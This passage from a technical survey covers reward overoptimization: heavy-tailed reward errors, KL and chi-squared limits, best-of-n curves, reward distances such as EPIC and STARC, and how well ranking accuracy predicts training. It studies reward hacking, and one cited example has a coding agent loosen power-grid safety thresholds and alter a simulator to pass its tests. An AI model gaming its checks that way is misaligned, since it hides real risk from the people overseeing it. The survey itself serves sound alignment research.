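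Their construction makes extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose a response scores above x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, so that the average score is 1.5. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and such responses average 1,500. A policy that gives them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.16 nats, minus a small correction. A policy that instead gives responses scoring above a million 0.01% of the time raises the average by about 150, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of more than 110 nats.

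If those extreme scores are all error, the policy responds as before 99.99% of the time and gains nothing in true quality. Any KL budget, however small, allows such a policy. With a KL penalty, there is no best policy, because the total Z in the tilting formula is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar result for a different optimizer, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the kept responses eventually returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper bound, both optimizers increase true quality without limit.

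The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. In the example, the base policy gives a response that scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ draws, so training on sampled responses would almost certainly never include one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Limiting the number of samples can protect against reward errors here, even though a KL limit does not.

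Bounding the reward also removes the heavy tail, as the centred sigmoid did in the earlier experiments. But it can introduce a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. A clipped reward would give a trading agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings with each of two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

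Random samples provide little information about the most extreme scores, so they also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that outputting it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem, by contrast, describes enormous gains for very little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and it measured the tails of the scores, so the tails of the errors can only be inferred.

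If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward in the experiments by Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. One of their examples shows that such errors can be harmful even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses with quality below −1 or above 1, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre ones in between. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

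As the threshold rises, this average approaches 1, rather than 0 as the paper states, because the better mediocre responses need slightly less luck to pass. Quality still remains bounded. The favourable result for light tails therefore depends heavily on independence, which probably doesn't hold for real reward models.

### How many times the curve can turn

For best-of-n, the shape of the true-reward curve depends on where the proxy's errors fall in its ranking. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy's scores. The average true reward of best-of-n is then the integral of r(u)nuⁿ⁻¹ from u = 0 to 1, where nuⁿ⁻¹ is the weight from the earlier divergence calculation.

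Suppose the true reward is r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, which follows the proxy closely up to about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The average true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which is 0.49 for a single response, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, and falls to 0.09 for n = 1,000. Errors that affect only a few percent of responses thus greatly reduce the average true reward once n is large enough that those responses are regularly selected.

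Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases by how the true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy's scale:

| True reward near the lowest proxy scores | True reward near the highest proxy scores | As n grows, average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Falls | Falls | Keeps falling |

They state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the true reward is 0 between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and in the top 0.001%, and 1 everywhere else. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.90 at n = 1, 0.05 at n = 50, 0.94 at n = 5,000 and almost 0 at n = 1,000,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

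The claim does hold, and the table is reliable, if r itself changes direction at most once. Even then, the true reward can fall from n = 1 onwards if r peaks low enough on the proxy's scale. The same condition applies to exponential tilting by percentile, so a KL penalty on the percentile reward gives the same four shapes.

The shape matters for stopping at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the best n using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It requires true scores, but only once, for calibration. They also use it to tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), so lowering λ reduces reliance on the proxy.

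One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy made to run opposite to the true reward in the top 5%. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In tests with trained proxies, some were misleading from the start, and in those cases it was best to leave the base policy unchanged.

### Limits that charge more for rare behaviour

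A KL limit is weak against heavy tails because making a very rare response somewhat common increases the KL divergence only slightly. The χ² divergence increases far more because it depends on the square of p/q. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence but about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000, to the χ² divergence.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They assume only that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Averaging over a new policy and rearranging gives

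true gain = [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × (average error)] / r.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no quantity with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy can average more than √χ² under the new one. Therefore

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. A proxy gain of 0.6 or less does not guarantee any true gain. If no response scores more than 3 standard deviations above the average, the guarantee disappears once χ² reaches 25. This result applies more widely than the one for light tails because the errors need not be independent of true quality, but it covers only a limited amount of optimization and requires an estimate of r.

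For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare occupancy measures. Limiting how much the action probabilities change is not enough, because small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range even though it usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on changes in action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward. For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are the same.

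They trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
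| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained on the proxy reward without a limit ended up worse than its base policy. The χ² penalty on occupancy measures had a clear advantage in glucose control and in the tomato-watering grid, but for the language model its lead of 0.13 was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a trainer normally can't observe. Limiting optimization also meant giving up some achievable reward. In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any of the limited policies.

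### What the base policy already covers

Even the best limit can't fully compensate for a reward model that is inaccurate on rare, good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how rare a target policy's responses are by its coverage coefficient C, the average of p/q over the target policy's own responses. It equals the χ² divergence plus 1. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses, then for every selection method there are cases where it falls short of the target by at least

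¼ × √(C × ε²).

Suppose the base policy gives the ideal response 1% of the time, so that C is 100, and ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall can then be at least 0.25. Even an ε this small allows an error of 1 on 1% of responses, and these may be exactly the ideal ones. More computation doesn't help, because the reward model lacks the necessary information.

Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee only if n is well chosen and the base policy makes none of the target policy's responses too rare. Good coverage on average isn't enough. Beyond some n, best-of-n performs worse. Huang and colleagues propose a method that accepts or rejects sampled responses to imitate the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus a χ² penalty. Extra samples then bring the method closer to that policy instead of continuing to raise the proxy reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,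 the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. A trainer still has to choose the weight of the penalty.

### Catastrophe from fixed outcome-based rewards

In the cases so far, reward errors have at worst wasted effort or produced a policy inferior to its base. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would cause much greater harm. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and that a designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator to pass the tests. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout.

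They call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and does no harm. The second is the value that results when an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one, which could mean rearranging the world for no good reason.

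The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D/a.

D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. Here b is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and the attainability a is the highest of these probabilities. The bound is large when a is small because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify many safe ones.

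With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a = 10⁻⁹, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A preference label carries at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would provide at most 300,000 bits, which is far too few. But a reward model built on a language model also draws on a large amount of human text, and nobody knows how many bits of that text concern what people want.

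Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, up to billions of terabytes, because they treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe. For D alone to reach a terabyte, b would have to be around 2 to the power −10¹³. That is conceivable if nearly all outcomes are meaningless strings of data. But the theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, so the futures an agent could bring about would be no better, on the whole, than random strings.

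The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. But reward models are useful because they generalize. In an extended version of the theorem, outcomes fall into groups with the same reward, and a becomes the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping changes little if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely", however, might contain some attainable outcome in almost every environment. The group's attainability would then be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

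Finally, the agent has to know its environment and maximize the proxy completely. No optimizer in the earlier experiments came close to that. The paper proves that limited optimization can be beneficial. Some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength beats the uninformed baseline, however few bits the designer provides, as long as the policies that look equally good without information differ in value. The proof doesn't give a way to find this combination or show how large the gain would be.

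The theorem therefore supports limiting optimization only under certain conditions, which are far from those of current training. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to systems that developers train with early stopping and then deploy with frozen parameters, since they no longer explicitly maximize a reward. They also suggest that a designer could avoid the problem by updating the reward while the agent acts, instead of fixing it in advance.

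### Matching the limit to the error

Distance from the base policy is a poor measure of danger by itself, because, as Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, it also matters where the proxy's errors lie. The choice of limit should therefore depend on the expected error:

| Difference between proxy and true reward | Limit that helps |
|---|---|
| Same policy ranking | None |
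| Independent error with light tails | None; any limit reduces the true gain |
| A different direction, with a known bound on the angle | Early stopping by the angle rule |
| Extreme scores on very rare responses | A χ² limit, a bounded reward or fewer samples, but not a KL limit |
| Errors in states that the base policy rarely visits | A limit on occupancy measures, but not on action probabilities alone |
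| Errors concentrated among the highest scores | A smaller n, or soft best-of-n, calibrated on true scores |

A trainer can't tell which row applies by watching the proxy reward, because it rises in all of them. Setting the limit well requires some evidence about the true reward, such as a bound on the angle, an estimate of the correlation or a sample of true scores. Without that evidence, a cautious limit may still be sensible if a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

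## Evaluating and choosing a reward for the optimizer that will use it

Someone with evidence about the true reward can use that evidence to set a limit on optimization and to choose which of several candidate rewards to train on. One way to choose is to compare the candidates directly with the true reward. Another is to train a policy on each candidate and compare the resulting policies, which can lead to a different choice.

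### Comparing rewards without training

The main argument for comparing rewards directly is that a trained policy reveals only part of the reward it was trained on. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it behaves perfectly. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state. Comparing the two rewards would expose the mistake before that happened.

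Such a comparison has to ignore differences that leave the policy ranking unchanged. EPIC, the distance that the paper proposes, first removes potential shaping. It replaces the reward for each move from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄,

where M(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. To see why this works, suppose someone shapes the reward with a Φ that averages zero. The reward for the move rises by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). M(s′) falls by Φ(s′) and M(s) by Φ(s), so the two middle terms together change by −γΦ(s′) + Φ(s), which cancels the shaping exactly. The last term takes care of a Φ with a different average.

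EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation.

For a language model that gives a single response, the first step just subtracts each prompt's average score. With equal weight on responses A, B and C, the rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) have a correlation of 0.79 and a distance of 0.33. The distance between (1, 0.8, 0) and (2, 1.6, 0) is zero.

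A small EPIC distance limits the damage from optimizing the wrong reward. If R₁ is the true reward, using the optimal policy for R₂ instead of the one for R₁ costs at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

in true return. ‖R₁‖ is the size of the true reward. K is a number such that neither optimal policy ever makes a move with more than K times its probability in the chosen collection. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a reward of size 1, it equals 1,600 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.125, and a larger K makes that threshold smaller still.

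In practice EPIC predicted training results fairly well. The paper's main test used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. For each reward, the researchers trained nine policies and measured their true return:

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.57 |
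| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", designed to mislead | 0.02 | −30.4 |

The mirage reward equals the true one except near a faraway spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. These distances were computed on data from random moves, which rarely reach that spot. Adding an expert's moves to the data raised the distance between the mirage and true rewards to 0.40. A direct comparison therefore depends on test data that include the places where an optimizer will end up.

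The two rewards learned from demonstrations also worked for some policies but not others. The method trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored below −27. The paper suggests that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made but not for the different moves new policies made.

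### Impossible moves and a tighter bound

EPIC's averages include moves that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Such moves never appear in a learned reward's training data, so its scores for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* addresses this problem with DARD, a distance that draws next states from a model of the environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, policies trained on a reward learned from labels had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for a reward learned from preferences. EPIC nevertheless placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true one, at 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the label-based reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. However, DARD assumes the environment will stay the same after deployment.

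In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that DARD has no bound on lost return and that impossible moves can still influence it. They also criticize EPIC's bound for depending on the size of the reward. A reward can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to the reward may be most of the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

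They propose a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that removes redistribution as well as shaping. One version starts from any fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random, and estimates the return V(s) that it earns from each state onwards. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with the average, over possible next states s′, of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

The subtraction removes shaping, because shaping the reward with Φ changes V by −Φ. The averaging removes redistribution, and dividing the result by its size removes scale. The last step is to compute an ordinary distance between the two results.

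The accompanying bound covers imperfect optimizers. Suppose training on R₂ moves a policy from π₁ to π₂ and doesn't lower its return under R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. Neither policy has to be optimal, so the bound holds wherever a run stops. There is also a lower bound. Some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance guarantees that a bad outcome is possible. For the rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), the worst case is a move from "always B" to a policy that answers A 20% of the time and C otherwise. The second return stays at 0.2 while the first falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is 60% of its range. Whether a particular optimizer would ever make this move is a separate question.

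Skalse and colleagues compared distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the true return lost by optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC metric. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a continuous robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the correct value is zero, and a distance of 1.71 for an opposite reward. They suspect that noise inflates all the estimates, so the order of the distances is more trustworthy than their values.

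### Why distances miss learning speed

A distance between rewards that ignores shaping, scale and redistribution doesn't measure their effects on learning. In the ten-state corridor, the shaped and unshaped rewards are at distance zero, although shaping made the first episode much shorter. A reward and its double are also at distance zero, but they lead to different policies under the same KL penalty.

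In one DARD experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The researchers trained policies on the true reward and on a version shaped by the distance to the goal. EPIC and DARD both gave this pair a distance of 0.00, but over five runs the shaped reward led to an average true return of 12.0 (standard error 0.20) and the true reward to only 9.61 (standard error 0.41). The true reward produced the worst policies of the six rewards tested. Even the reward learned from preferences, which was the furthest from the true reward by DARD, led to a return of 10.8. In the robot-arm task, shaping made no clear difference, with returns of 78.4 and 82.4 (standard errors 3.2 and 1.1).

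Distances can also count differences that barely affect training. If a reward model misjudges a response that the policy almost never gives, the error changes the policy ranking but has little effect on a short run of policy-gradient training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of all three kinds of distance in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They argue that an error that changes the policy ranking may be harmless or even helpful for policy-gradient training, and that a change that preserves the ranking may slow training down.

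The distances still measure whether two rewards define the same task, which matters most when the optimizer is strong, unknown or likely to change. But they are poor predictors of which reward will train a particular learner faster.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that a reward describes how good outcomes are. He argues that in policy-gradient training, a reward is a source of updates that strengthen some of a network's behaviour. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to recognize trash and carry it to the can. If the robot later learns about the button, it won't necessarily try to press it, because training didn't strengthen button-pressing.

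Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to a reward-maximizing policy don't apply to real agents, because they require far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it.

Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximize, meaning rewards for which every optimal policy does what people want. He thinks that training won't produce a maximizer, and that researchers should instead ask what kind of behaviour a reward will build up in a given network.

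Turner's claim about what goals trained systems will have is speculative, and the essay offers no experiments to support it. One commenter agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but doubted the particular departures from optimality that Turner describes. Turner's claim about how rewards act during training is better supported. For example, a response that a softmax policy never gives has no effect on training, however high its reward.

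But the reward's maximum still matters, especially as a trainer applies more optimization. In the overoptimization experiments, longer training moved policies towards responses that the proxy overrated, whether or not the policies had reward as a goal.

### The optimal reward problem

If a reward is a tool for training, one can define the best reward as whichever produces the best-trained agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues formalize this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using an analogy to evolution. Animals explore and play from birth, although neither activity feeds them directly. Presumably evolution made these activities rewarding because animals that enjoyed them had more offspring.

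In their framework, a fitness function F scores an agent's whole lifetime, and the designer looks for the reward

r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h),

where h is the history of a particular agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from a given distribution. The agent only ever tries to earn r, and F only judges the result. The definition includes the learning algorithm, so two agents in the same environment can have different optimal rewards.

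In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when the optimal reward differs from the designer's own goal. They conjectured that the two are the same for an agent without limits, since it can maximize the designer's goal directly. For a limited agent, a different reward may partly compensate for the limits.

They tested this with a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors, and a worm appears at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward is 1 for each worm. The alternative reward has two parts:

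reward = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second part, while returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9w₂. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulating the bird with many combinations.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. With eight steps or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, and no alternative reward improved on the obvious one. In between, an alternative reward helped a great deal, because it kept the bird exploring systematically when the worm was too far away to plan for. At some depths, the bird did at least as well with the alternative as it would have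 with the obvious reward and two more steps of planning.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. The paper reports worms per step, which over 200,000 steps amount to:

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 1,200 |
| Planner rewarded only for eating | 2 |
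| Planner with the best alternative reward | 14,900 |
| Planner that also remembers where it has looked | 23,100 |

The planner did far worse than random movement when it was rewarded only for eating, probably because its model couldn't predict where the next worm would be. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. This reward is a very inaccurate description of the designer's goal, since an action that the bird hasn't taken for a while can earn more than a worm. Yet the planner using it ate thousands of times as many worms as the one with the correct reward.

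The table leaves out the computation needed to find the weights. The designers had to simulate many agents in the same environment where the final agent would act, and score each by the true goal. For a large language model, each trial would be an expensive training run. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) reduces this computation by adjusting the reward with gradient steps during the agent's lifetime. Giving the bird a memory also helped more than changing its reward. And because Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward separately for each planning depth, their results don't show how a reward designed for a weak planner would affect a stronger one.

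### How well ranking accuracy predicts training results

Developers of language models usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response comparisons in which it ranks the responses in the same order as the true reward. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2 use this measure, and the score they give a reward model does not depend on the policy or optimizer it will be used with.

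Accuracy ignores how far apart a reward puts the responses that a policy is likely to give, which is its reward variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance makes policy-gradient training slow, however accurate the reward. To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards. A strong public reward model played the role of the true reward and labelled the data. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A further reward kept the true ranking of responses but reduced the gaps between them. The researchers put all rewards on a common scale, so the variances of these four are comparable:

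| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with reduced gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Correlations this high call for some caution because they appear to rest on only six rewards. The researchers also built one of those rewards to be accurate but slow, which helps explain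 the negative correlation with accuracy.

Shang and colleagues ran a broader test with 13 public reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model three times on each reward model, again using a separate reward model as the true reward. They also developed harm-aware accuracy, a measure based on which reward model mistakes should affect policy gradient training. If a response scores below the policy's current average, training generally lowers its probability, so ranking it too high usually does no harm.

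Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses to a prompt an average score of 0.5, and scores the better of two test responses 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the worse response still scores below the policy's average. If the worse response scored 0.7, both measures would count it as a mistake.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the achievable gain. But the correlations were still weak, all below 0.4 and some negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

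One weakness of the new measure is that it would give full marks to a reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average, even if some were excellent and training should have encouraged them. Shang and colleagues name two broader obstacles. Rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, and benchmarks often omit the prompts and responses that matter in training. Accuracy predicted the results markedly less well when they measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of on examples from the training prompts.

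A trainer could instead optimize against each reward model and compare the curves of gold reward, as in the overoptimization experiments. Doing this with best-of-n takes fairly little compute because it requires no training, but the reward model that does best under best-of-n may not do best under a policy gradient. Razin and colleagues note that no reward can beat a perfectly accurate one under best-of-n, so the reward that kept the true ranking but reduced the gaps would have come first there, even though it was among the slowest in policy-gradient training.

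### What a fair comparison has to fix

A claim that one reward is better than another is therefore incomplete without a description of the training.

**The base policy** matters because it learns only from rewards on the responses it generates. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much.

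The same applies to rewards that a program computes. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. If the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. In some other cases only partial credit worked, so the initial success rates alone don't determine which reward to use.

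The algorithm determines which features of a reward have an effect. Shaping changes Q-learning but not an exact policy gradient, GRPO removes the scale of each prompt's rewards, and best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Testing a reward with one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform with another.

**Reward normalization** prevents a difference in units from being mistaken for a difference in quality. A larger reward scale can have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty or a larger learning rate. One solution is to put all rewards on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues did. Another is to tune the learning rate and the penalty separately for each reward, with the same number of trials. Separate tuning is closer to what a trainer would do in practice, but it takes more compute.

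**How optimization effort is measured** can change which reward looks better. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate rewards typically reached a given level of true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. An accurate reward with low variance can therefore do worse than another reward at equal training time but better at equal divergence. Training time is the natural measure if computation is the main constraint, while divergence makes more sense if the trainer wants to preserve the base policy's other abilities.

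**The stopping rule** decides which part of the curve counts. Take the earlier base policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, and suppose the true reward is (1, 0.8, 0). One run trains on this reward and another on a faulty version, (1, 0, 0), that gives no credit for B. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the true returns are approximately:

| Steps | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the faulty reward |
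|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The true reward does better at first because B is common and nearly as good as A. The policy then gives B almost every time, and A takes about 40,000 steps to become as likely as B. The faulty reward avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. A trainer who stopped after 100 steps would choose the true reward, one who stopped after 2,000 would choose the faulty one, and one who could run 100,000 would have no reason to prefer either.

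Razin and colleagues observed the opposite switch in actual training. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, the Pythia model gained more true reward from training on a proxy than from training on the true reward itself. The proxy agreed with the true reward on only about two thirds of comparisons between the model's own responses, but it gave those responses much more widely spread scores. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the model exploited the proxies' errors, so the true reward was the better one to train on for a long run.
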